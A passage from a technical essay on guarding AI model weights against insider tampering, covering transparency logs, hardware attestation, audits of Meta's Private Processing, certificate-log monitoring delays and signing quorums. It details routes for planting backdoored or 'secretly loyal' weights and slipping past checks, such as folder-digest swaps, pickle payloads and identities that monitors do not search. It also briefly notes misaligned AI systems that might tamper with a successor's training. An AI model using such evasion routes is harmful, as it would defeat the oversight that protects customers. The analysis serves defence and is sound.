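To withdraw something sooner, Meta puts it on a revocation list, which Cloudflare also signs. The phone and the protected machines reject anything on the list. Meta publishes a new list every three hours, and each signature lasts 24 hours. Since Meta's own servers deliver the list, an insider could keep supplying an old list that omitted a bad model, but only until its signature expired.

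These limits would do little if the insider could set the clock back, so each confidential virtual machine gets the time from an authenticated source when it starts, then counts forward with a timer that the server's administrators can't influence.

Revocation still depends on somebody at Meta deciding that a model is bad. If the insiders' colleagues don't suspect anything, an altered model in the log stays valid for months.

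### Private weights in a simple log

Researchers can inspect the logged programs, but Meta keeps the models and system prompts private. Outsiders see little more of these than a digest and the time it was logged. When Hess and colleagues reviewed the design, Meta planned to share private items with outside firms under confidentiality agreements. In the current white paper, Meta describes these items as "maintained internally" and doesn't mention review by outside firms.

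Meta also discloses in a footnote that the log doesn't use a Merkle tree and is "a simple log maintained by a third party". The proof that accompanies the weights is Cloudflare's signature on their digest, which shows that Cloudflare vouched for the digest but not that the digest is in the same list everybody else sees.

Hess and colleagues had objected to this in 2025. Nothing connected one epoch to the next, so two people who wanted to know whether they had seen the same history had to compare every epoch. They suggested including the previous log digest in each new one:

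D₁₀₁ = SHA-256(D₁₀₀, T₁₀₁)

Here T₁₀₁ is the item logged at epoch 101. If two readers agree on D₁₀₁, they must also agree on every earlier digest. For the longer term, the auditors recommended a Merkle tree and pointed to Sigstore's Rekor as an existing solution. Meta left the matter unresolved. It replied that two separate companies would have to cooperate to cheat and that future versions would allow a cryptographic check. The footnote was still there fourteen months after the final audit report.

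### Four flaws in the first version

Six consultants from Trail of Bits examined the system in February 2025, with full access to its source code. The threats they considered included Meta engineers who construct malicious weights and load them into the protected machines. They reported 28 problems, eight of them high-severity. Meta fixed 16 completely and four partly before launch, according to the firm's *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*. Several of the 28 would have weakened the link between the log and what the machines ran.

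Finding 23 bears most directly on weights. The confidential virtual machine compared private items, such as weights and prompts, with their log proofs, but it started the service even when the comparison failed. When the auditors altered one of these items, the checking program reported an error and stopped, but the main service kept running, and a user could not have noticed. An insider could therefore have served weights that were not in any log. Meta made the service depend on the check, and the auditors confirmed that a failed check now prevents the service from starting.

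Finding 20 was that phones and servers checked that Cloudflare had signed a digest, but not which namespace the digest belonged to. An insider could have put malicious software into a test namespace that nobody monitored and then used it in production. The same gap applied to weights. Meta restricted its software to a set of trusted namespaces, which addressed the problem with test namespaces, but the auditors wanted each connection to require the exact type of machine it needed. The 2026 white paper describes separate policies for each service that name the required namespaces, which appears to meet this request.

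Entries also had no expiry date (finding 21), so an insider could have revived an old version with a published vulnerability and directed users to it. Meta introduced the lifetimes described above, initially three weeks for the virtual machines.

Finding 19 is subtler and concerns how Meta computed the digest of a folder. The program sorted the files by name, computed the digest of each file's contents, and combined these digests in order. It left out the names themselves. Suppose an insider submits a folder with two files, and later gives the server the same contents under different names:

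| | First file | Second file |
|---|---|---|
| **Folder in the log** | "archive", containing altered weights | "model", containing genuine weights |
| **Folder on the server** | "model", containing altered weights | "spare", containing genuine weights |

In both cases the folder's digest is H(H(altered) ‖ H(genuine)), so the machine accepts the second folder. A reviewer who examined the first would find the genuine model under the expected name and might dismiss the other file as a leftover. The OpenSSF manifest doesn't have this weakness because it includes each file's path.

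It is unclear whether Meta has fixed this. Hess and colleagues list it as resolved in their summary but unresolved in their detailed results. The detailed results are more convincing because they include Meta's reasons for leaving it. Meta argued that private items can't contain code that runs on the machine, and that code review and access controls make the attack harder. That addresses the risk of stolen messages, but swapped weights don't need to contain code.

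The auditors rated findings 19 and 23 as low severity, which makes sense only because Private Processing exists to keep messages confidential. In a system meant to guarantee the weights, a failed check that didn't stop anything would be among the most serious flaws.

One recommendation from Hess and colleagues would combine a log with split approval. Before a software digest was published, it would need approval from an engineer responsible for the change and a security representative from an independent team, who would confirm that the digest came from the recorded build process. Meta responded by automating its builds and verifying where each program came from. The same two-person rule would suit weights if the security representative compared their digest with the one in the evaluation team's report.

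### Apple's log of code

Apple built a comparable service for the AI features on its devices. In *Private Cloud Compute*, Apple promised to publish in an append-only log the digests of all code that runs on the service's servers. A user's device encrypts the key to each request only for servers whose attestation matches a logged release, so a server with unlogged software can't read the request even if somebody redirects it there. Apple operates the log itself, whereas Meta relies on an outside company.

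It is less clear whether the log covers weights. Apple protects model files on its servers against tampering in the same way as code, but it promises log entries only for code. If weights are not logged, insiders who could get Apple's internal approval for an altered model would not have to publish anything.

Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) reported that the cryptographer Matthew Green found it unclear which machine-learning code Apple would release for inspection. Apple has since given researchers a good deal of software. With the tools in Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, they can verify that the log is consistent, download each release, and run it on a Mac. They test it with demonstration models, so they can study how the software handles data but not how Apple's production models behave.

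In 2026 Apple began extending the service to Google's data centres, where it runs models that Apple developed with technology from Google's Gemini family. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, the extension adds an append-only ledger of all participating hardware. For components that could leak user data, attestation must rest on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors. A root of trust is the hardware or key from which a chain of checks starts. Apple keeps control of the software, and its devices trust only what Apple has approved. Apple planned to phase in the full protections over the summer preview period. It promises to publish all binaries (the compiled programs) but again makes no such promise about weights.

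### Google's version, and what all three protect

Google announced its own service, Private AI Compute, in November 2025. It runs Gemini models on Google's AI chips in a protected environment and uses attestation between the machines. It is unclear whether a user's device would refuse weights missing from a public log, or whether anyone outside Google would run such a log.

NCC Group, a security firm, reviewed the service for Google. It found a timing weakness that might help identify users, and attestation flaws that could let someone interrupt the service. It concluded that Google had greatly limited the risk of user data being exposed unless the company as a whole decided to expose it. That is a reasonable standard for protection against a rogue engineer, but not against the company's leadership.

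All three companies set out to protect their users' data, which explains why they treat weights differently from programs. Outsiders need to inspect a program because it can copy messages to another server, whereas weights in a format that can't contain code can't send anything anywhere by themselves. But a model with a secret loyalty could slant every summary it wrote without breaking the system's privacy promises. Of the three designs, Meta's comes closest to what a customer worried about altered weights would want, because it clearly logs the weights' digests and checks them before loading.

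### A customer that runs the files itself

The agency in the running example can enforce a log rule without waiting for the rest of the industry. It has the weight files on its own disks and decides what its servers will load. Its verifier should reject a model unless all of the following are true:

- the signature comes from the identity that the agency expects;
- the digests of all 52 files match the manifest;
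- an inclusion proof ties the signature to the log;
- enough independent witnesses have countersigned the tree head;
- the release is recent enough, and no trustworthy revocation list names it.

The agency must also get the log's public key and the list of witnesses from somewhere other than the vendor. Meta's finding 23 is a warning about the last step. The agency should change one byte of a weight file and confirm that the model fails to start, because a verifier that only writes an error message to a file offers no protection.

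Some older file formats, particularly Python's pickle, can run code when a program opens the file. Trail of Bits has demonstrated an attack, Sleepy Pickles, that replaces a model's weights while the model is loading. An insider group could sign and log such a file, and its digest would match the log, but the weights in memory would differ from those an inspector would find in the file. The agency can avoid this by accepting only formats that hold nothing but numbers. Meta moved Private Processing to software that doesn't load models from pickle files after its auditors raised the same concern.

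The agency's main difficulty is getting the vendor to log its signatures. If the vendor doesn't, the strict verifier will reject all the vendor's models, including the genuine ones. Browser makers could threaten a certificate authority with the loss of nearly all its customers, but a single agency can only take its own business elsewhere. The agency could write the requirement into its contract, and if several large government buyers did the same, the vendor would have good reason to comply.

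### A customer of an online service

A second agency might use the same model through the vendor's ordinary online service (route 5), where it has no files to check. Even if the vendor logs every release, nothing connects the answers the agency receives to any digest in the log.

Attestation can supply the missing connection if the vendor runs the model on suitable hardware. In a system like Meta's it works as follows.

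1. As the virtual machine starts, a security processor inside the main chip computes a digest of its firmware, operating-system kernel and startup settings.
2. Each layer of software checks the next before running it, up to the program that checks the weights against the log and loads them.
3. The agency's software sends a fresh random number. The chip returns a signed report that covers the startup digest, the random number, the log proofs and a public key belonging to the virtual machine.
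4. The agency's software checks the report against the chip manufacturer's root key and the log operator's key. It then encrypts its text so that only the holder of the matching secret key, inside the virtual machine, can read it.

The random number stops an insider from replaying an old report. The public key stops the insider from showing the agency a genuine machine's report while sending the agency's text to a different machine. If everything works, the agency knows that its answers come from weights with a logged digest, almost as if it had checked the files itself.

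But it has to trust the hardware and its manufacturer. Whoever controls AMD's root key could certify a false chip, and Meta treats collusion with its hardware suppliers as out of scope for its defences. Each chip also contains its own secret key. Anyone who extracted it could sign reports for any weights on any computer, and the agency would accept them. Trail of Bits warns that AMD's design doesn't fully protect against advanced physical attacks, and that researchers have recently published such attacks on AMD's and Intel's systems. An insider with access to the data centre is better placed than most attackers to try one.

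Meta logs the certificate digest of each processor it uses, so it can spot a chip that doesn't belong to it. Hess and colleagues point out that outsiders can't tell from these entries whether a listed chip is intact. Apple's requirement of two independent roots of trust is stronger, because an attacker who broke one manufacturer's hardware would also have to break another's.

The report is also useless if the machine loads something that the startup digest doesn't cover. Trail of Bits found two such gaps in Meta's first version, one in a settings file and one in the tables that describe the hardware to the operating system. An insider could have used either gap to take control of the machine while its attestation still looked valid. Meta's software also failed to verify the graphics processors that perform most of a model's calculations. The auditors worried that an insider could substitute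 a fake processor that recorded messages, and it could presumably also have run a different model. Meta fixed all three problems before launch.

The vendor of an ordinary online service also knows who is sending each request, so a group of insiders could send one agency's requests to altered weights and everyone else's to the approved model. Meta and Apple make this difficult by hiding a user's identity and internet address while their systems choose a machine to handle the request. To reach a particular person, an insider would have to run the altered model on enough machines to receive that person's requests by chance. A government agency with its own account and contract probably wouldn't have this anonymity, so it would depend more on the log check.

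Finally, the agency has to rely on whoever writes the software that performs these checks. If its staff use a chatbot through a web page, the vendor's servers send the page's code on every visit, and a group that controls those servers could leave the check out for that agency alone. WhatsApp's checks are in an app that users install through Apple's or Google's store, which makes it harder to deliver a special version to one person. Even so, Hess and colleagues excluded from the scope of their audit an attacker who compromised the stores and sent different users different versions of the app.

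## Would anyone notice a bad log entry, and how soon?

If the agency's verifier refuses unlogged weights, an insider group has to publish the digest of its altered weights in the log before the agency will run them. Critics argue that a bad entry has not been detected until somebody reads it, realises that it shouldn't exist and acts on it, whereas advocates of logs tend to treat publication itself as detection. Whoever monitors the log can recognise a bad entry only if they know what the vendor authorised.

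A website's owner knows which certificates for the site are legitimate, which *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (2026) calls the ground truth. For model signatures, the vendor has this knowledge, but some of the insiders may be running the vendor's monitor.

### The Google certificate of September 2015

Website certificate logs have a track record, and the Symantec case is their best-known success. *Improved Digital Certificate Security* (Somogyi and Eijdenberg, 2015) dates the unauthorised certificate for google.com to 14 September 2015, at about 19:20 GMT. Google published its account on 18 September, so it took at most four days to find the log entry, discuss the cause with Symantec and block the certificate's key in Chrome. But the certificate was valid for only one day, so an attacker with the secret key could have finished using it before the public heard about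 it.

Google also used the logs to correct Symantec's first count of its unauthorised certificates. It then asked the company why it had missed the others, according to *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (Sleevi, 2015).

Other victims did less well. Some of the certificates were for opera.com, and Opera's *Misissued certificates* says the browser maker learned of them when it was informed the following week. Those certificates may not have been in any log, since Chrome then required logging for only one type of certificate.

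Google could act quickly because the entry contained the readable name google.com and people at Google were looking for it. A model's digest contains no readable name that would help someone recognize the entry.

### Twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1

Cloudflare runs a free service at the internet address 1.1.1.1 that looks up website names for millions of devices. Anyone who had a certificate for that address and could intercept the traffic could pose as the service to devices that trust the issuer. Between February 2024 and August 2025, a Croatian certificate authority called Fina issued twelve such certificates without permission. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) gives a full timeline.

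Fina said it had entered the wrong address while testing its systems. The certificates went into public logs. Fina revoked nine of them before anyone reported the problem, some within minutes, but three were still valid in September 2025.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 May 2025, 22:56 | Fina issues the certificate |
| 1 September, 05:23 | Someone posts about a suspicious certificate on Hacker News, a technology forum |
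| 2 September, 04:50 | Cloudflare receives a report through its vulnerability programme and misjudges it |
| 3 September, 02:35 | Cloudflare receives a second report and misjudges that too |
| 3 September, 10:59 | Cloudflare's team picks up a report on a public mailing list |
| 3 September, 12:08 | Cloudflare declares an incident |
| 3 September, 21:27 | Microsoft, whose software trusted Fina, tells Cloudflare that it is blocking the certificates |
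| 4 September, 06:13 | Fina revokes the certificate |

The certificate was valid for 102 days, and the first public report came after 99 of them. By then, the earliest of the twelve certificates was more than eighteen months old.

Cloudflare failed to notice bad entries in certificate logs, even though it operates such logs and offers its customers a monitoring service. It blames three failures of its own. Its alerts didn't work for certificates issued to IP addresses. It had too many legitimate certificates to review by hand, and it hadn't built a good enough filter. It also hadn't turned on alerts for all its domains, because they were so noisy.

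Cloudflare's customers also had trouble with too many routine alerts. *Certificate Transparency Monitoring is now generally available* quotes one who turned off alerts everywhere after a stream of routine renewals and "wasn't even actually reading them by the end". Cloudflare now filters out certificates that it issued on a customer's behalf. According to its *Certificate Transparency Monitoring*, alerts are still off unless customers opt in.

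There is no evidence that anyone misused Fina's certificates or tried to hide them, and their contents were suspicious to any reader because they named a fictional company called TEST D.D. and websites that were mostly unregistered. An insider group would make its entry look routine, but a model vendor might publish only a few dozen releases a year, which one person could easily review. However, if the vendor follows Sigstore's recommendation to build signing into every training pipeline and signs each intermediate model under the same identity as its releases, a bad entry could be one of thousands.

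### How much do outside monitors miss?

Many website owners rely on outside services to read the logs for them, because reading the logs themselves would mean processing a lot of data. Li, Lin and colleagues (2019), in *Certificate Transparency in the Wild*, calculated that even the smallest adequate set of logs grew by 28 gigabytes a day in 2018. They asked five monitoring services for all valid certificates belonging to the 1,000 most popular websites, then compared each answer with the combined results of all five. The best service missed 12.6% of the certificates and the worst missed 52.3%. For sites ranked between 500,000 and one million, the services missed between 0.2% and 6.7%. All five services found the right certificate for every top site that had only one.

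Andrew Ayer, who founded SSLMate, one of the monitoring companies, disputes this. When Kimura (2023), in *Reliability of Monitors*, asked a mailing list about the problem, Ayer replied that the researchers had read only the first page of his service's multi-page results. He said that they had also counted preliminary versions of certificates as missing when his service had returned the final ones, and that they couldn't name any properly logged certificate it had missed. Ayer has a commercial interest, and his reply covers only one of the five services.

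*Certificate Transparency Revisited* (Sun, Lin and colleagues, 2024) partly supports him. The researchers queried six services every day for 52 days in early 2020 and collected 964,050 different certificates. Each service failed to return between 8.4% and 65.7% of them on at least one day when it should have. But SSLMate and crt.sh eventually returned every certificate, so their failures were delays or temporary errors. Entrust's service never returned more than half of them, mainly because it stopped at 5,000 results per search.

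Sun and colleagues also show how an attacker could exploit such a flaw. Entrust's search was case-sensitive, so a certificate for "WwW.fAceBOoK.cOm" would not have appeared in a search for the usual spelling, although browsers treat the two as the same name.

These figures are six years old and describe logs with billions of entries. A vendor with forty model releases more closely resembles the small websites, for which the better services missed almost nothing. The capital-letter trick is more relevant to models, because it works whenever a monitor searches for fewer identities than the customer's verifier accepts. If the agency accepts a signature from any account at the vendor's domain, but the monitor searches only for the release account, two engineers can sign with another account and the monitor won't report it.

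### What Sigstore asks signers to monitor

Sigstore advises signers to watch Fulcio's certificate log for unauthorised use of their identity, and verifiers to look for alerts from monitors that check whether the logs have stayed consistent. Its free program, rekor-monitor, can both search for identities and check consistency. In the example in Sigstore's *Using rekor-monitor to Scan Your Transparency Logs*, the program runs hourly, searches for identities the user has listed, and opens a GitHub issue if it finds any. It can also send email and search for the fingerprint of a long-lived key.

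The program reports every match, including planned signatures, so a person still has to compare each match with what the vendor meant to sign. If the release team runs the monitor, a member of the insider group can remove an identity from the list or close the issue with a note that it was a test. A separate security team would be better, and an outside firm better still. *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* proposes a system of receipts that would let a website owner test whether a hired monitor had failed to raise an alarm. The log is public, so the agency can run rekor-monitor too, but it has no list of what the vendor approved.

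Signers also need to check that the program covers the type of entry they create. According to Sigstore's threat analysis, the program matches identities only in the type that the project's general signing tool creates by default. Newer versions may cover more types. A vendor can find out by signing a harmless test model and seeing whether an alert arrives.

Sigstore made its claim about rogue insiders in April 2025, but the monitoring tool rekor-monitor was still being prepared for production use that December, according to Trail of Bits' *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025). The firm had just added support for Rekor's new version and for checking certificates, and it named a hosted service with a simple sign-up form as a possible next step.

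There seems to be no published count of how many signers monitor their identities. The closest evidence is in *Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing*, for which Kalu, Chen and colleagues (2025) interviewed 17 security practitioners about Sigstore and heard very little about monitoring or witnesses. These practitioners probably knew more about the subject than most signers do, because they were recruited mainly through the professional networks of people who develop software-signing tools. Some may monitor without having mentioned it, but the interviews give no reason to think that monitoring is common.

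### Four parts of the delay

The time between a bad signature and the end of the harm has four parts:

- **Publication:** the log's operator adds the entry.
- **Polling:** the monitor next reads the log.
- **Recognition:** somebody realises that the vendor didn't authorise the entry.
- **Response:** the vendor or the customer confirms the problem and takes the model out of use.

Sun and colleagues found that almost all logs add website certificates within minutes, and that slow monitoring services cause most of the delay before an entry becomes searchable. Nearly all the late results from one service, SSLMate, appeared within two days, while those from another, Censys, took up to 15 days. *Postcertificates for Revocation Transparency* (2022) measured a shorter typical delay for Censys, which found most certificates soon after publication.

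Suppose the agency's staff send the model 40,000 requests a day, and the agency installs altered weights as soon as they are in the log. The table uses invented but plausible times for two situations. In the first, an honest employee outside the insider group receives the alert and has a list of what the vendor approved. In the second, the monitor has only a digest, and nobody suspects anything until six months later, when a researcher notices the model behaving oddly.

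| | Reader knows what was approved | Reader has only a digest |
|---|---|---|
| **Publication** | 10 seconds | 10 seconds |
| **Polling** (hourly, so half an hour on average) | 30 minutes | 30 minutes |
| **Recognition** | 2 hours | 180 days |
| **Response** | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| **Total** | about 26.5 hours | about 181 days |
| **Requests answered by altered weights** | about 44,000 | about 7.2 million |

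Polling every minute instead of every hour would save less than half an hour in either case. In the first, response takes nine-tenths of the total time, so the vendor would gain most by rehearsing how it withdraws a model. In the second, recognition takes more than 99%. Similarly, in the real Fina case, 97% of the certificate's life had passed before the first public report. The 180-day figure could also be far too low, because auditors who only question a model can miss a secret loyalty altogether.

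The response depends on who receives the warning. Cloudflare misjudged two reports even though it had good reason to want them, and at a model vendor the person who reads such reports might be one of the insiders. Google and Microsoft didn't need the certificate authorities' permission to block the certificates in their own software. The agency can likewise stop using a model without waiting for the vendor to agree that something is wrong, so anyone who finds a suspicious entry should tell the vendor's customers as well as the vendor.

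### Making the entries readable

The vendor can help people recognize a bad entry sooner by publishing a list of the version, date and manifest digest of every official model release. Anyone can then compare the list with the log. If the list has forty releases and the log has forty-one entries, someone should ask about the extra entry.

The vendor could say that the extra entry was a test. Symantec and Fina both said this, and Fina added that it had destroyed the secret keys, but Cloudflare could not confirm that. To rule out this excuse, the vendor can sign its tests under a separate identity that customers' verifiers reject. Every entry under the release identity should then be on the list.

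A careful group could avoid creating an extra entry by signing the altered weights in place of the approved ones, leaving forty releases and forty entries. The list exposes this only if its digests come from people who obtained them independently. If the release team copies the digests from the log, they will match whatever the team signed.

The evaluators could provide the independent digests. Their report to the signers contains the manifest's digest, and they would also sign that report with their own key and publish it in the log. A simple program could then look for a report matching each release and raise an alarm within the hour if it found none. The agency's verifier could also refuse to load a model without a matching report, which would prevent the attack instead of revealing it. Outside evaluators would be the most convincing, since a group at the vendor couldn't sign in their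 name.

This protects against an insider who misuses the signing account or copies the key. But it doesn't help if the group altered the weights before the evaluation (route 4), and neither does the signers' own comparison of digests.

Vendors may also object because a release list could reveal a confidential customer's custom model or an unannounced product. The vendor could list such a model by only its digest and its evaluator's name, and outsiders could still check that an evaluation exists. Meta currently offers less than that for its private WhatsApp models.

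### Waiting before use

The agency could also refuse to run any model until its log entry reaches a set age. If publication, polling, recognition and response together take less time than the waiting period, the agency never uses the altered weights. In the first situation above, a three-day wait would reduce the 44,000 requests to zero. In the second, the agency would start using the altered model three days later and still run it for about 178 days. Waiting therefore helps only if somebody can recognise a bad entry quickly.

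A three-day wait would have made the google.com certificate useless, since it expired after one day, but would have made almost no difference to the Fina certificate that went unreported for 99 days.

The agency would need to measure the age from the times on the witnesses' countersignatures, because a group at the vendor could put any date in a release note. It would also need to get a fresh list of withdrawn models at the end of the wait, because the group could otherwise hold back the warning.

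The main drawback of the three-day wait is that it also delays genuine improvements. If the vendor discovers that its current model writes insecure code, the agency has to keep using that model for three more days or switch it off. If urgent fixes were exempt, insiders would describe their altered weights as urgent, so the agency could require an outside evaluator's signature for any release that skips the wait.

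### Keeping the weights for later audits

Advocates of logs also argue that a log helps even if nobody recognises a bad entry soon, because it keeps a lasting record of which weights existed and when. If researchers develop a reliable way to find secret loyalties in 2030, they can apply it to a model from 2026 and use the logged digest to prove that they have the right files. The vendor couldn't pass off a cleaned-up copy, because its digest wouldn't match. An insider group would therefore have to worry about detection methods invented later as well as those in use today.

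This works only if somebody keeps the files, because nobody can reconstruct weights from a digest. Forty releases of one terabyte each fit on two large hard disks, so storage isn't the obstacle. Leaving the only copy with the vendor would be a mistake, because the group could delete it and call this routine housekeeping. The agency already has the files and could keep every version it has run, if its contract allows that and lets it show them to an auditor.

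For a model that customers reach only over the internet, the vendor would have to deposit the weights with a third party. The third party should recompute the digests of all 52 files on arrival and compare them with the log. Otherwise, the group could deposit a harmless model under the altered one's name. The third party should also confirm publicly that it has the files, so that outsiders can spot a log entry that has no matching deposit.

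A deposit of frontier weights would attract thieves, and many vendors would refuse to hand over their most valuable property unencrypted. Encryption makes the depositary's check harder, because the digest of an encrypted file differs from the one in the log. Somebody has to decrypt the files once on a secure machine, check the digests, and confirm that the stored encrypted copy came from the same files. Afterwards, the vendor and the depositary could each hold a share of the decryption key, but the vendor could then block an audit by losing its share. To prevent that, a third organisation could also hold a share, with any two of the three able to decrypt.

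Old files are especially useful when the archive contains both the approved model and an altered version of it. An auditor can subtract one set of weights from the other to find every number that changed, even for a backdoor as small as the one Tanveer planted. The auditor would still have to work out what the change does. If the group altered the weights before the vendor saved any approved version, the auditor has no unaltered copy to compare against and has to rely on whatever detection methods exist by then.

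A later audit can't undo what the model has already done. By the time the researcher in the example raises the alarm, the agency has acted on millions of answers and may have installed code that the altered model wrote. The agency would have to review all of that work, which it can do only if it kept records of the requests and answers. The prospect of discovery in 2030 may not deter a group that needs the model's help for only a few months, or one that expects to control the vendor by the time anybody asks for the files.

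## Could a small group gather enough signers?

A quorum of k stops a group only if fewer than k signers belong to it and the group can't command, deceive or replace the others. A group that expects to control the vendor may already include the person who gives the signers their orders. Advocates of quorums point out that under a 3-of-5 rule, two conspirators can't produce a signature. Critics reply that this offers little protection unless the other three signers are free to refuse.

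### The odds for three of five

Suppose each of n signers is corrupt with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that exactly i of them are corrupt is C(n, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, where C(n, i) is the number of ways to pick i people from n. The group needs at least k corrupt signers, so its chance is the sum of the cases from k to n:

P = Σᵢ₌ₖⁿ C(n, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ

Take the agency's vendor, with its 3-of-5 rule, and let p be 5%. That figure is invented, and nobody knows the true one.

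- Exactly three corrupt: 10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² = 0.001128
- Exactly four corrupt: 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 = 0.000030
- All five corrupt: 0.05⁵ = 0.0000003

The total is about 0.12%, or one in 860. With a single signer it would be 5%, so the quorum makes a bad signature about 43 times less likely.

Now add a 2% chance, also invented, that one superior wants altered weights signed and can direct all five signers. The total becomes

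0.02 + 0.98 × 0.00116 = 0.0211

or about 2.1%, which is 18 times higher than before. Nearly all of it comes from the superior. The table shows how little the size of the quorum matters after that.

| Rule | Signers corrupt independently | With a 2% chance of a corrupt superior |
|---|---|---|
| **1-of-1** | 5% | 6.9% |
| **2-of-5** | 2.3% | 4.2% |
| **3-of-5** | 0.12% | 2.1% |
| **4-of-5** | 0.003% | 2.0% |
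| **3-of-10** | 1.2% | 3.1% |

Requiring four signers instead of three cuts the independent risk to about a fortieth, but it lowers the total only from 2.1% to 2.0%. Halving the chance of a corrupt superior would bring the total down to 1.1%. Vendors that add eligible signers for convenience increase the independent risk. If any three of ten can sign, as in the last row, that risk is ten times what it was with five, because the group has more people to choose from.

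The 0.12% figure applies before any signer has decided to attack. Once one has, she needs only two of the other four to join her, and the chance that at least two of them are corrupt is 1.4%. She also has to find them, and if she approaches one of the four at random, there is a 95% chance that she reveals her plan to an honest colleague. The formula leaves out this risk of exposure, which is probably the biggest advantage of a quorum.

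The formula also assumes that signers fail independently, but colleagues often don't. They may share a grievance, own stock that rises when the model ships, or rely on the same tool, as Bybit's signers relied on the same web page. If five signers have the same AI assistant compare the digests, they have in effect made one comparison, and Banerjee and Aarne count misaligned AI systems among the possible attackers, since such a system might tamper with the training of its successor.

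### What an executive can override

The 2% represents Banerjee and Aarne's concern about senior leaders. They argue that these leaders often have authority to override security controls, can present unusual access as a business need, and may influence the reviews that are supposed to catch them. Banerjee and Aarne expect the temptation to abuse this power to be greatest when capabilities jump suddenly, because whoever controls the model then could use it to shape policy or public opinion.

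Theranos, Enron and Volkswagen's emissions fraud have been cited as precedents. None involved a signing key, so they are weak evidence about quorums in particular. But Volkswagen's case suggests that many people can keep a secret, since engineers and managers had to cooperate for years to put cheating software into diesel cars.

However, an executive's actions are visible across the company, while junior engineers attract much less attention when they handle weights and training data, as Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge. An executive also probably can't operate the HSM, so she would have to ask someone who might refuse or tell others. Criminal penalties should deter some of the people she asks, but Banerjee and Aarne know of no case that tests whether the main US computer-fraud law covers employees who use legitimate access to subvert a model.

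What an executive can do with an "override" depends on which power she holds. The power to appoint signers is the easiest to abuse, because using it looks like ordinary management. Over a year she can move three signers to other jobs and choose their successors without corrupting anybody, and an HSM administrator will issue the new smartcards. If the customers' verifiers hold the list of keys, as in The Update Framework, the existing quorum has to sign each change, but honest signers have no reason to refuse when a colleague has moved to another team. After the third replacement, the executive has her majority. The agency can at least see the changes, because it receives the file that lists the keys, and three new keys in a year would justify a question. A vendor could slow this down by giving signers fixed terms and letting someone outside the executive's chain of command appoint them.

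The executive can change the quorum with one instruction to an administrator if the rule is a setting in the release software or the HSM. She can't change it that way if the agency's verifier counts the signatures, as with a multi-signature, because her authority covers only the company's own systems.

At most companies, an executive decides what counts as an emergency and so when emergency keys can be used. That executive could misuse the keys without inventing an emergency, by waiting for a real security flaw and signing the altered weights as the fix.

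Replacing the key that verifiers trust is the most complete way around the old quorum, because its signatures are no longer needed. The vendor generates a new key, announces that it has lost the old one, and publishes the replacement on its website. Sometimes the announcement will be true. For example, a vendor may have lost too many shares of a threshold key, in which case the old signers can't vouch for the new one. The agency can't tell from the announcement alone whether it is true. A vendor that signs through Sigstore has no long-lived key to replace, but whoever administers the release account can reset its login and give somebody else the new login.

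*Security and Privacy Assessment* (Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues, 2025), an audit by the security firm NCC Group, describes a similar problem in WhatsApp's Private Processing. Phones originally got one of their encryption keys straight from Meta. The key helped hide who was sending a request, so Meta could have removed a chosen user's anonymity by giving that person a different key. Meta fixed this, and phones now check the key against a signing key held by Fastly, the outside company that relays the requests. The agency could likewise accept a new model-signing key only after an outside party of its own choosing has confirmed it.

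### Two-party control at Anthropic

Some AI developers already require two people for sensitive actions. Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* (2023) called two-party control necessary for advanced AI and recommended it for every system used to develop, train, host and deploy frontier models. Under this design, nobody has standing access to critical systems. Engineers must ask a coworker for temporary access and give a business reason. Anthropic wrote that it was putting such controls in place and that large technology companies already used them widely, partly to protect against insiders. It gave no figures on how often they fail.

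In May 2025 Anthropic listed two-party authorisation for access to model weights among more than 100 security controls, whose main purpose was to stop sophisticated criminals and other non-state attackers from stealing the weights. The insider group wants instead to change the weights and send them out, signed, through the normal release process. Two-party authorisation can hinder both, but a control designed to prevent theft may mostly monitor large outgoing transfers. Anthropic also lists change management, the procedures for reviewing alterations to its systems, which is more relevant to the insider problem.

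Requiring a coworker's approval is also weaker than it sounds if any coworker can give it. Suppose each member of a team of 30 independently has a 5% chance of being corrupt. A corrupt engineer needs only one corrupt colleague, and the chance that at least one of the other 29 is corrupt is 1 − 0.95²⁹, or 77%, though she still has to work out who it is. An honest colleague may also approve the request, because he sees only a plausible reason for access and may need the same favour tomorrow. A signing quorum with a few named members, each of whom recomputes the digests, requires more work from approvers and leaves the engineer fewer people to try.

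### Keyholders outside the vendor

Everyone at a company ultimately reports to the same few people, so a vendor can't eliminate the signers' common superior by rearranging its own staff. But it can give some of the keys to people who don't work there, as the operator of the DNS root does with its crypto officers.

The number of outsiders has to fit the quorum. Suppose the vendor gives two of its five keys to outsiders and leaves the rule at three of five. The superior's three employees are still enough, and the total risk stays at 2.1%. If the vendor raises the rule to four of five, the superior needs at least one outsider as well. With the same 5% for each outsider, the chance that at least one of the two is corrupt is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%, and the total becomes

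0.02 × 0.0975 + 0.98 × 0.00003 = 0.0020

or 0.2%, about a tenth of the earlier figure. The price is that the two outsiders can block any release if both refuse, though neither can do it alone.

Having outsiders hold three of the five keys under a 3-of-5 rule would also help, bringing the total to about 0.4%. But those three could sign a model as the vendor without any of the vendor's staff, which few companies would accept. So the quorum should be larger than both the number of keys held inside the vendor and the number held outside.

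Who should the outsiders be? Each candidate in the table could hold up a release if the rule made its signature necessary.

| Keyholder | What it could check | What it could block | How others could pressure it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A customer**, such as the agency | The digests, and the model's behaviour on its own work | Its own installation already; as a signer, everybody else's too | The vendor could delay its updates or offer a discount |
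| **A government evaluator** | The digests, and the results of tests that use classified information | A release that fails those tests, or one that displeases a minister | Its own government could order it to sign |
| **An auditor** | The digests, approval records and training records | A release with missing or inconsistent records | The vendor chooses it and pays it |
| **A rival** | Whether the manifest matches the evaluators' report | A competitor's launch, with an obvious motive to delay it | The two companies could agree to pass each other's models |
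| **A foundation** | The digests, and whether the signers followed the procedure | A release that skipped a step | Its donors may include the vendor |

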